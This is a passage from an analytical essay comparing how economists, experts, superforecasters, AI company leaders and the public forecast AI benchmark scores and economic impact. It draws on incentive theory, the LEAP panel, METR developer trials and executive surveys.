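| Accuracy | 0.50 | 70 |
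| Reputation, with trusting clients | 0.25 | 65 |
| Winner-take-all contest | 0.62 | 72.4 |

Ottaviani and Sørensen find that if clients realize forecasters are shading their forecasts toward the public expectation, the forecasts are no longer pulled that way, but they become vaguer. The forecaster can credibly tell clients that the result will be higher than expected, but not how much higher.

Concern for reputation could therefore lead forecasters to underestimate AI test results. If the public expectation is too low, as it was for MATH, forecasters who stay close to it will predict lower scores than their private evidence justifies. This is a weak explanation for the Hypermind forecasts, because the entrants were competing for money rather than clients, but it could apply to researchers with professional reputations to protect.

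Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, combined both rewards in one model. Forecasters report honestly only if the incentive to move toward the public expectation exactly cancels the incentive to move away from it. Even when they don't report honestly, their errors average out to zero, because the rewards make them too cautious or too bold without favouring high numbers over low ones. Forecasts lean in one direction only when the forecaster wants the audience to believe something in particular. The paper's examples are company managers, politicians in office, and stock analysts whose employers want business from the companies they cover. Executives who sell AI have a similar incentive.

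### Evidence from jobs with different rewards

Laster and colleagues tested their idea on 1,197 forecasts of US economic growth that 129 organisations gave to the newsletter Blue Chip Economic Indicators between 1976 and 1995. Forecasts from industrial corporations, which mostly want them for their own planning, differed from the consensus by 0.37 percentage points on average. Those from independent forecasters, who depend on attracting clients, differed by 0.82 points. The type of employer explained about 10% of the variation in the size of these differences but less than 1% of the variation in their direction. Publicity seekers were therefore bolder without being more optimistic, as the model predicts. But these data can't rule out that independent forecasters were bolder because they used more unusual methods.

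Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that economists made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they became older and more established. The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996) describes an early version of the study, which covered 118 economists and 15 statistical models in Business Week's annual survey from 1971 to 1992. For every ten years of experience, a forecaster's prediction of economic growth moved another 0.22 points from the consensus, a large change when growth is often only 2% or 3%. Forecasters who stayed with one employer changed little. The big increase came from 11 people who founded consulting firms named after themselves, which suggests that the need for publicity mattered more than age. But this group is small, and people who start such firms may already be unusually bold.

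The finding also depends on the survey. Stark's *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) contradicted Lamont's results and attributed the conflict to a difference in how the two surveys work. Business Week prints forecasters' names, while the Survey of Professional Forecasters is anonymous. Ottaviani and Sørensen take Stark's results as evidence that anonymous forecasters face similar incentives, though the results could also mean that anonymity removes the reason to show off. The slides *Biased surveys*, using data from the same anonymous survey, estimate that forecasters' honest beliefs are 30% to 100% less spread out than the forecasts they submit. Anonymity may therefore be a poor way to find out what forecasters really believe, particularly if they give the survey the same numbers they give their clients.

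Stock analysts, who forecast companies' earnings, offer better evidence on optimism. Their employers may earn fees from those companies or commissions from people who buy the shares. In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) followed about 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000. Without salary data, the researchers measured analysts' success by their moves between more and less prestigious houses.

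| Analyst's record | Move up | Move down |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely accurate compared with other analysts | 52% more likely | |
| Extremely inaccurate compared with other analysts | | 62% more likely |
| Mostly above the consensus, at equal accuracy | 90% more likely | 38% less likely |

These figures are relative changes in likelihood. If 10% of analysts would normally move up in some period, a 90% increase would make it 19%. Accuracy helped analysts' careers, but so did optimism. When analysts covered a company whose shares their employer was helping to sell, accuracy mattered less to their careers and optimism mattered more. Accuracy also mattered less in 1996–2000, the years of the internet stock boom, than in the decade before.

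A similar pattern appears where employers have less obvious reasons to want good news. Kisgen, Osborn and Reuter (2016), in *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies*, found that Moody's was more likely to promote accurate analysts but less likely to promote those who often downgraded companies. Analysts who were accurate but not very negative were about twice as likely to be promoted.

Both studies show that employers reward optimism, or something that goes with it, but the analysts who move up may sincerely believe their optimistic forecasts. If so, employers are choosing optimists, and analysts are not making their forecasts more optimistic than their beliefs. To find out whether rewards change what the same person says, researchers have to vary the rewards. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, reports a laboratory experiment that did this. Participants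 wanted to appear well informed to evaluators, who could compare each report with the actual outcome. They reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain. That fits the theory, since people have less reason to move toward the public expectation when it is vague. By this logic, the pressure to appear sensible should be weaker on questions about AI's long-run impact than on questions with a firm consensus.

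### Tetlock on pundits

Writers on forecasting often cite Philip Tetlock for the claim that famous experts are worse forecasters. *The problem with punditry*, his own summary of a 20-year project, covers thousands of predictions that hundreds of experts made about dozens of countries. People he calls boomsters gave a 65% probability to optimistic scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and doomsters gave 70% to pessimistic scenarios that came true 12% of the time.

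The Brier score penalizes these errors heavily. If the boomsters had forecast 65% every time, their average penalty would have been 0.38. Forecasting 15% every time would have given an average penalty of 0.13, and forecasting 50% every time would have given 0.25.

But the boomster and doomster figures describe people with extreme views and don't measure fame. Tetlock does report that experts devoted to one big theory made more mistakes and got more Google hits than experts who drew on many ideas, but the article doesn't give the size of the difference. In *Everybody's an Expert*, a New Yorker review of Tetlock's book, Menand quotes him as finding that "experts in demand" were more overconfident than colleagues who worked "far from the limelight". In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock adds that diffidence is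 the wrong strategy for an expert who wants media attention.

The findings support the idea that the media reward confidence and seldom punish mistakes, which means a high G and a low C in the speaker's calculation. They don't show whether experts become more confident to get on television or producers invite those who were already confident. The doomsters are a useful check on the AI pattern because they were as overconfident as the boomsters, or slightly more so, in the opposite direction. A pundit effect alone should therefore produce some commentators who announce AI's effects far too soon and others who dismiss them far too firmly.

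### Tournaments and surveys distort answers too

Paying for accuracy keeps forecasters honest only if the payment follows a proper scoring rule, and a prize for first place doesn't. Suppose 100 people enter a contest with one question, all of them believe the chance is 20%, and the lowest penalty wins. If everyone reports 20%, each has a 1% chance of the prize. If one entrant reports 0% while the others still report 20%, that entrant has an 80% chance of winning alone, because the event probably won't happen. Even reporting 100% would give that entrant a 20% chance, far better than the 1% from reporting honestly.

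The contest reaches equilibrium, as in the growth example, when 80 entrants report 0% and 20 report 100%. Each then has a 1% chance of the prize again, and nobody gains by changing their report. The mean report is 20%, which is what every entrant believes, but an organiser who publishes the median would publish 0%, which none of them believes. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that forecasters still exaggerate when judges score several variables together, so using more questions doesn't solve the problem.

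Hypermind's usual scoring avoids this, but small rewards give forecasters only a weak incentive to be accurate. Suppose a full point of Brier penalty costs $80, about what the average entrant stood to earn per test. A forecaster who believes 20% and reports 30% adds 0.01 to the expected penalty, which costs 80 cents. Honest reporting still has the best expected payoff, but the loss from a ten-point exaggeration is so small that even a mild outside interest could outweigh it. Small rewards also give people little reason to spend an afternoon checking how fast scores have been rising.

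Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, can have the same problem, and the outside interests can be much larger. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that people with stakes in AI companies may manipulate prices to influence public beliefs about the arrival of AGI. The risk is greatest for events many years away, because few people trade on them, so one rich trader can move the price.

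Respondents to an unpaid survey have no prize to distort their answers, and if the survey is anonymous, they get no publicity either. But they also lose nothing by answering carelessly, giving a round number or predicting the future they would like to see. In Steinhardt's comparison, the AI experts who had money at stake did better, which fits this, although they were also different people from the survey respondents.

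These distortions don't easily explain why forecasts for MATH and MMLU were too low. First-place prizes encourage more extreme forecasts in both directions, and low pay should make answers noisier without making them systematically low. Low effort might bias forecasts downward if people take the shortcut of assuming that next year will look like this year, but that bias would come from the shortcut, and people with no financial interest would share it.

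### When a bold claim is honest

The public speaker in the first example thought the claim was 20% likely to be true but presented it as certain. A company leader who sounds just as bold may really believe the claim, for at least two good reasons.

The first is private information. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, the honest forecast gives more weight to private evidence when that evidence is more reliable. A leader who has watched an unreleased model at work might have evidence four times as reliable as the public's. In the earlier example, that leader's honest forecast would be 76, which is bolder than the 72 of an ordinary forecaster trying to win a prize. So a leader whose forecast is far from the consensus isn't necessarily exaggerating.

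Comparing forecasts with outcomes can help show whether forecasters exaggerate. An honest forecaster's errors shouldn't be predictable from the forecast, so forecasts far above the consensus should turn out too low about as often as too high. If a forecaster exaggerates, the forecasts furthest above the consensus should usually turn out too high. Laster and colleagues report that the economists Ehrbeck and Waldmann tested this on forecasts of US Treasury bill rates. When a forecaster moved 0.10 percentage points above the previous month's consensus, the forecast error rose by 0.056 to 0.079 points, so more than half of the move was error.

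Economists disagree about why forecasters exaggerate their differences from the consensus. Ehrbeck and Waldmann think the forecasters are overconfident, and that the result is hard to explain as deliberate strategy. Laster and colleagues reply that deviating makes sense for forecasters who want publicity. The test can detect exaggeration, but it can't distinguish a forecaster who misleads others from one who is sincerely wrong. It also needs many numerical forecasts and a known consensus, which company leaders rarely supply.

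The second reason is that leaders can help make their forecasts come true. Nearly all the models above assume that forecasters can't affect the outcome, which is reasonable for an economist predicting national growth. But an AI company's forecast can attract investors, engineers and customers. If announcing a product target raises the chance of reaching it from 20% to 35%, then 35% is the honest public forecast, even though the leader thought the chance was 20% before announcing it.

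A chief executive can tell the company's own programmers to use AI, which helps a forecast like Amodei's about code come true, but can't make hospitals employ fewer radiologists. If influence explains much of the leaders' boldness, they should be most accurate about their own companies' products and revenue and least accurate about employment elsewhere.

Leaders also back their forecasts with money. Sarma and colleagues treat the huge investment in AI infrastructure as an implicit forecast by companies with something to lose, which is evidence that the claims are more than talk. But they caution that the firms with the largest investments often make the most aggressive claims, so the spending doesn't independently confirm the claims. They add that a firm may invest to keep a competitor from getting there first, even if its managers think AGI is some way off.

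### Optimism without any reward

The *selection effect* that O hEigeartaigh described, in which optimists choose to work in AI, is one form of the population effect. Suppose equal numbers of graduates give a 10%, 30% and 50% chance to AI transforming the economy within 15 years, so their average is 30%. If 5% of the first group, 10% of the second and 30% of the third go into AI, the average among those who do is 41%, even though nobody has changed their mind or said anything they don't believe.

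The field's forecasts will be too early if the right answer is 30%, but selection doesn't determine who is right. Enthusiasts may have chosen AI because they understood it sooner than others, and the mathematical results of 2026 favour some of them over their critics. Selection continues after people join the field. Investors probably back founders with ambitious forecasts, and journalists quote the boldest of those founders, so the public hears from people selected several times, partly for optimism.

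Economic forecasters' political opinions seem to affect their forecasts even without any difference in pay. Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2025) summarises a paper by the economists Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert, who matched forecasters in a Wall Street Journal survey to their political parties. Under Republican presidents, Republican forecasters predicted 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points more growth than Democratic ones, and the Republicans' forecasts were less accurate. Both groups publish under the same rules in the same survey, so sincere conviction is a natural explanation. But some may have clients or colleagues who like to hear good news about their party.

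Four kinds of comparison could help to separate incentives from selection in AI.

| Comparison | If rewards cause the optimism | If selection causes it |
|---|---|---|
| The same person's public claim and private forecast | The private forecast is less optimistic | The two agree |
| The same person before and after joining an AI company | Optimism rises on joining | Optimism was already high |
| The same person after leaving and selling their shares | Optimism falls | Optimism stays high |
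| The same group with and without pay for accuracy | Pay brings forecasts down | Pay changes little |

None of these comparisons is perfect. Someone who joins an AI company learns things that outsiders don't know, so they may become more optimistic because of evidence. People who leave may have left because they had lost faith. The fourth comparison is the most reliable if the researcher assigns the payment at random. Even then, payment could lead people to think harder and change their honest opinions, so different answers wouldn't prove that the earlier ones were insincere.

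Studies of AI forecasts have mostly compared groups of forecasters without varying their rewards. Todd's ranking, for instance, compares different people who also have different rewards, so it can't separate the two effects. The *AI 2027* scenario partly separates them, because its writers don't sell AI models but were still early on many measures. However, its success brought them a great deal of attention, so it removes the reward from sales but not the reward from attention.

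A tournament removes more of the difference in incentives by putting both groups under the same rules. Sarma and colleagues describe the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists discussed long-term dangers for months and still disagreed substantially about the risks from AI. Different prizes can't easily explain that disagreement, because both groups were in the same tournament. But the specialists still had different careers and reasons for entering the field, which the discussions couldn't change.

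## Different groups asked the same questions

Company leaders on podcasts and forecasters in tournaments rarely answer the same question, so it is hard to tell how much their beliefs differ. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) by asking several groups the same questions. The institute began LEAP in June 2025 and plans to survey the panel about once a month for at least three years.

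*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three surveys. The 339 experts who took part were 119 AI policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 industry staff and 68 economists. The institute also recruited 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

Each survey has five or six questions, each with background information, a recent value where one exists, and a written rule for settling the answer. For events, panelists give a probability. For quantities, they usually give three numbers, which they think the result has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. Anyone can later use those numbers to estimate an outcome percentile.

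Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, superforecasters $1,000, and members of the public $8 per survey, regardless of how well they forecast. The institute also awards prizes for accuracy, using the same proper scoring rules for everyone. But the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on a survey, while the median expert spent 44 and the median member of the public 29. The median expert spent about eight minutes per question, including the time to write an explanation. Todd, a member of the panel, describes some of his answers as rushed.

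The experts who agreed to take part also differed from the full group the institute invited. About 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about advanced AI, compared with 14% of those invited. 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to the underrepresented groups and found that this barely changed the results. But weighting can't correct the results if the lab employees who ignored the invitation think differently from those who accepted it.

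### How far the groups disagreed

Murphy and colleagues compared the four expert groups on 68 forecasts for which a higher or lower number clearly meant faster AI progress. Four groups make six pairs, so there were 408 comparisons. Only 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level.

If the groups held identical views, chance would produce about 20 such differences. The extra dozen is weak evidence of real disagreement, because many of the 68 forecasts cover different dates or percentiles for the same question, so an unusual set of answers to one question could produce several significant differences.

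A test on small groups can also miss real differences. Murphy and colleagues measure the gap between two groups with *Cliff's delta*. If each person in the first group is paired with each person in the second, Cliff's delta is the share of pairs in which the first person gives the higher forecast, minus the share in which the second person does. Experts and the public had a delta of 0.26 on the number of robotaxi trips in 2030, which means that, ignoring ties, the expert gave the higher number in 63% of pairs.

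With 76 people in each group, the test would detect a gap of 0.26 about 80% of the time. It would detect a gap of 0.1, roughly the average gap between experts and superforecasters, less than a fifth of the time. So computer scientists and industry staff probably don't disagree strongly overall, but the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

Superforecasters and the public differed from the experts more often.

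| Compared with experts | Expected less progress | No significant difference | Expected more progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 26% of forecasts | 69% | 4% |
| Public | 71% | 9% | 21% |

In these figures, the superforecasters appear much closer to the experts than the public does, but this is partly because the groups differ in size. With 1,400 members of the public, even a small gap is statistically significant. A delta of 0.085 between experts and the public was significant on one robotaxi forecast, while a delta of 0.14 between experts and superforecasters was not significant on a forecast about drug sales.

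The median forecasts show the size of the disagreements more directly.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath by the end of 2030 | 75% | Similar to experts | 50% |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 18% | Similar to experts | 10% |
| US ride-hailing trips by robotaxi, 2027 | 7% | 2% | 5% |
| US ride-hailing trips by robotaxi, 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
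| Global private investment in AI, 2030 | $260 billion | Similar to experts | $183 billion |
| Sales of newly approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |

The public expected less than the experts on all six questions, by roughly similar proportions for test scores and economic effects, as a population effect should produce. The superforecasters showed no such consistent pattern. They agreed with the experts on mathematics, expected far fewer robotaxis than even the public did, and expected far more from AI in drug discovery.

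The robotaxi forecasts differ mainly in timing. Murphy and colleagues estimated that driverless cars provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. If that share doubled every year, it would reach about 2% in 2027 and 17% in 2030. The superforecasters' 2027 forecast matches this path, and their 2030 forecast implies slower growth afterwards. For the experts' 7% to be right, the share would have to almost triple every year until 2027. It could then grow by about 40% a year and still reach 20% in 2030.

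Panelists with high forecasts pointed to the growth of Waymo, the largest US robotaxi service. One of them said it had grown 8.5-fold in the year to March 2025. Panelists with low forecasts recalled broken promises about self-driving cars and argued that companies have to adapt the technology to each new city, including snowy ones. Both sides accepted that the cars worked in some places, so they disagreed more about rollout than about capability.

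### Industry staff and company leaders

Murphy and colleagues contrast the median expert on their panel with the public claims of company leaders, most sharply on jobs. In May 2025 Amodei said AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the US to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. The middle half of the experts' forecasts ranged from a 4% fall to a 5% rise.

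Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compare the leaders' claims directly with LEAP's questions. Amodei gave no probability and was talking about unemployment among all workers. The panel's question covers only white-collar jobs and doesn't isolate AI's effect on them, so a panelist who expected a recession could give a low forecast without expecting AI to have any effect. The institute left estimating AI's own contribution to later work, including *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026).

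A second contrast relied on a question that the paper at first misreported. The institute described futures with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each future, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the original paper reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

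The blogger titotal showed in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that a predicted share of votes can differ greatly from a probability. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of colleagues to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. Conversely, a panelist with the same view of their colleagues who predicts a 23% share believes rapid progress has only about a 4% chance.

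Nobody knows how many panelists did this calculation. At least one superforecaster admitted answering the simpler question about probability, and others probably did too. The institute corrected the wording, and *Introducing LEAP*, its launch post, now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Karger, one of the paper's authors, replied to titotal that each of the main findings has several pieces of evidence behind it. That is fair, since the answers about jobs also suggest that the experts expected less than the leaders, but the 23% figure can't measure how much less.

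Industry staff on the panel did not differ systematically from the other experts, although they work for the same kind of company as the leaders. This counts against the idea that the AI industry attracts optimists, because employees would then be more optimistic too. It fits better with explanations that apply only to leaders. Leaders have to attract investors and customers, and boards may prefer to appoint bold people.

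However, only 20 of the industry group's 76 members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Some of the others worked for smaller AI companies, and their forecasts might obscure those of people closer to the most advanced models. But if all 20 had given higher forecasts than everyone in another group, and the other 56 had matched that group, Cliff's delta would have been 0.26, which the test would usually detect. So the 20 can't have been extremely bold on most questions, though they could have been somewhat bolder than the other groups.

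The panel also can't separate the effect of a leader's role from the effect of a leader's rewards, because the institute pays employees for accuracy and publishes their answers as part of a group's median. Employees and leaders might both sound bolder on a stage than on a LEAP form.

The disagreement between leaders and experts doesn't show which of them was right. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said his company was close to solving a Millennium Prize problem and that people would see this within a year or a year and a half. Most panelists who thought this unlikely ignored the remark or dismissed it as corporate talk, but one cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to those problems.

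In September 2026, OpenAI used AI to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hassabis was wrong about the company, and the period he predicted had ended about two months earlier, but he was much closer than the people who discounted the claim.

### What has happened since the forecasts

Murphy and colleagues planned to score each group as its questions settled. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this for an older project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports nearly identical accuracy for superforecasters and domain experts on short-run questions. For LEAP, the institute has commented on individual results, and Todd has compared several more forecasts with outcomes.

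The table gives the median expert's forecasts. Where the experts also gave a range, the figures in brackets are the medians of their 25th and 75th percentiles.

| Question | Type | Forecast | Outcome so far | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Benchmark | 31% (23–41%) | 40.7% | Late |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | Benchmark | 55% (38–70%) | 94% by September 2026 | Very late |
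| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | Benchmark | 75% (52–93%) | 94% by September 2026 | Very late |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard problems), 2026 | Benchmark | 14% | At least 33% | Very late |
| AI solves or substantially helps solve a Millennium Prize problem | Capability | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 | Two by November 2026 | Very late |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2025 | Impact | 4% (2.5–6%) | 5.7% | Slightly late |
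| Robotaxi share of trips, 2027 | Impact | 7% (2–15%) | Not settled | |
| Global private investment in AI, 2027 | Impact | $200 billion (150–260) | Not settled | |

The experts' first FrontierMath forecast was not bad. They made it in the summer of 2025, when the best score in the background information was 19%. The year-end result fell just below their 75th percentile, at an outcome percentile of about 0.74. The later forecasts look much worse. By September 2026 the score had already passed the median expert's 75th percentile for the end of 2030. Only 23% of experts and 6% of the public had expected a score of 90% or more by then.

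Respondents to a separate survey covered by Epoch AI did better on the same question. Their median prediction for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly the actual score. They forecast earlier than the LEAP experts, when the best score was 2%, or 24% after OpenAI released results for its o3 model. The LEAP experts were nine points further off, even though they were predicting over a shorter period.

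This looks like a population effect on a benchmark question, but the starting values may explain part of it. Someone who starts from 24% will find 40% easier to imagine than someone who starts from 19%. The respondents in the separate survey also erred in both directions. Their forecast was far too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test (62% forecast, 82% actual), and too high on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test (88% forecast, 80.9% actual).

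The LiveCodeBench Pro forecast was proved wrong sooner. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted a score of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, and the institute concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

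The jump is less dramatic than it sounds, because the set of hard problems had only 15 items. A score of 33% is five correct answers, and Todd's figure of 53% would be eight on a set of that size. A reader pointed out beneath the institute's post that the best earlier models had solved only one problem each, but together they had solved three. One or two lucky answers could move a score on so few problems by several points, but they couldn't close the gap between 14% and 53%.

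Among the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes was solved in September 2026, and an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, followed in November. The median expert had given a 10% chance of one such result by the end of 2027. The first result therefore came before the median expert's 10th-percentile date, which becomes an outcome percentile above 0.90 after the usual reversal. The tenth of experts who gave the highest probabilities had put the chance by 2027 at about 45% or more.

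The institute may still score the low forecasts for 2027 as correct. Under the prize rules, mathematicians must have at least two years to examine a published solution before anyone can receive the money. If the institute waits for an award, the Navier–Stokes solution can't count before September 2028. Several panelists gave low numbers for this reason. Their forecasts could be good predictions of how the question would settle but little evidence of when AI would solve the problem.

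The forecast for work hours also appears to have been slightly too low. The result of 5.7% lies between the median expert's 50th and 75th percentiles, with an outcome percentile of about 0.71. The outcome percentile for FrontierMath on the same date was 0.74, so for the end of 2025 the same experts underestimated a test score and use at work about equally.

But the work figure depends on a baseline that was revised after the forecast. The institute told panelists that generative AI had assisted about 2% of US work hours in 2024, and the median expert expected that share to double to 4%. A later version of the study behind the 2% gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the 5.7% comes from the revised method, the share grew by about 40% from that midpoint, so the experts overestimated the growth even though they underestimated the level.

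The range in the revised study is also so wide that it includes 5.7%. Impact questions often have this problem. Epoch AI can run FrontierMath on a new model and publish a score, but estimates of work hours depend on what people remember doing and on how researchers convert their answers into hours.

The robotaxi and investment questions ask about 2027 and 2030, so it is too early to judge the forecasts. The investment question may be a poor measure of the AI boom even after it resolves. It uses a series from Our World in Data, a research website, that mainly counts private investment in AI start-ups and can leave out data centres, chip factories and publicly traded companies' spending on their own research. A forecaster who correctly predicted an enormous expansion could therefore still give too high a number.

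One of the panel's impact forecasts, the superforecasters' figure for the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, was clearly late. The early LEAP results therefore show late forecasts on tests and, by a smaller and less certain margin, on use and revenue, which differs from the familiar pattern.

### How the groups changed their minds in 2026

In its eighth survey, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute repeated a question from the first one about how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. Panelists answered on a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised by analogy with earthquakes. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Each panelist assigned probabilities to the levels, and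 the institute averaged them.

The changes appear in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The figures for superforecasters and experts cover the 264 people who answered both times, so any shift comes from people changing their minds, not from a change in who took part. The superforecasters' answers changed most, which cut the gap between them and the experts by more than half, from 0.36 to 0.17. The gap between the superforecasters and the public doubled.

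The group that had expected less changed its forecasts more, as we would expect if both were learning from the same news. This suggests that part of the original gap came from how much attention each group had paid to AI, which can change faster than temperament. We won't know whether the new forecasts are better until the question resolves in 2040. The averages also don't show how much individual forecasts moved in both directions. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one.

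On some questions the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts. Their median date for an AI model that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. They also expected AGI slightly sooner, in 2047 rather than 2050. The institute defined AGI as an affordable system that outperforms nearly all professionals on almost all of their non-physical work. Todd's ranking, in which superforecasters gave the latest dates, fits their older forecasts better than these newer ones.

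Even the revised forecasts may underestimate the pace of progress. The survey also asked experts to predict METR's 80% time horizon, the measure in Todd's comparison, at the end of 2026. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. In less than three weeks, the best result had risen by 1.6 of the 1.9 hours that the experts had expected over eight months. Todd had forecast six hours for the end of 2026 and in October considered that forecast on track.

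### Programmers, economists and the same trial

METR also ran an experiment in which several groups forecast AI's effect on real work, and all of them were wrong in the opposite direction. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI tools.

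Before starting, the programmers forecast how much time AI would save them. The researchers also asked economists and machine-learning experts to forecast the result. The table applies these forecasts to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| Who | Time with AI, per 100 minutes without it |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 minutes |
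| Programmers' forecast beforehand | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. The estimate is rough because there were so few of them, and the plausible range is 2% to 39% longer. Even the low end of that range is far from what any group forecast.

In the trial, the forecasts of the most and least optimistic groups differed by 15 minutes, but the smallest error was 43 minutes and the largest 58. Replacing the economists with the programmers would have removed about a quarter of the error. The incentive effect also explains the errors poorly, because none of these forecasters was announcing a product, and the programmers still believed that AI had saved them time after finishing the work.

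Unlike in most forecasting questions, the forecasters in this trial were estimating the effect of existing tools, so they could be wrong without misjudging the future of AI. They may have assumed that tools that did well on short, self-contained programming problems would also help with a huge project that the programmer already knew well. The result also applies to a narrow situation, and the same tools might have helped a lot if the programmer had been new to the project or the project had less strict standards.

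*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes the first results of a larger experiment that METR began in August 2025. Programmers who returned from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a range of 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited programmers took an estimated 4% less, with a range of 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include zero effect.

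METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, which made a fair experiment harder to run. Some refused to take part, and others held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand. AI would probably have helped most with those tasks.

If the 18% is about right, the programmers' original forecast of 24% was fairly accurate for the tools available a year later. The economists' 39% is still at the far edge of the plausible range. On this reading the forecasts were early, the programmers' by about a year, which is a much smaller error than the 19% slowdown suggests. But the two experiments used different tasks and some different people, so we can't tell from them exactly when the change happened.

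### Executives whose companies buy AI

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Around 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% said it had had no effect on their employment or productivity over the previous three years. Most arguments about AI hype concern executives whose companies sell AI, but far more executives run companies that buy it, and they have less reason to exaggerate what it does.

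The executives expected larger effects over the next three years. On average, they forecast that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and reduce employment by 0.7%. Employees who answered a separate survey expected AI to increase employment by 0.5%.

The two groups disagree about whether jobs will rise or fall, but both expect a change of around 1% or less. Their forecasts are far closer to each other than to that of a company leader who warns of unemployment at 10% or more. Being an executive therefore doesn't seem to produce dramatic forecasts by itself, but selling AI or working close to the most advanced systems might.

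Employees and executives also have different reasons for their answers. Executives decide how many people to hire, so their forecast is partly a plan, and they may know about unannounced job cuts. Executives who have just spent money on AI have a reason to expect it to pay off, while employees may hope that their jobs are safe. Neither group receives a reward for accuracy.

The same executives who reported almost no effect in the past three years expect a noticeable one in the next three. That forecast could be reasonable, because the tools have improved quickly and companies need time to reorganise their work. It could also repeat the familiar mistake of expecting the benefits too soon. The forecasts run to about the start of 2029, when a follow-up survey of the same firms could check them against the results.

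## The same forecasters asked both kinds of question

Comparing groups on one question shows how much the forecasters matter. An organiser can measure the effect of the question only by asking the same people different kinds of question for the same rewards.

Hardly any studies have deliberately compared how well the same people forecast AI benchmarks and AI impact. The best evidence comes from tournaments and surveys that happened to ask about both benchmark scores and other subjects, few of which were clear cases of impact.

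### Test scores against chips, papers and share prices

In 2019 the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money and horizons of six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of them had a clear answer. The foundation's analyst calculated the outcome percentile for each question from the site's combined forecast when the question closed. The questions fell into four categories.

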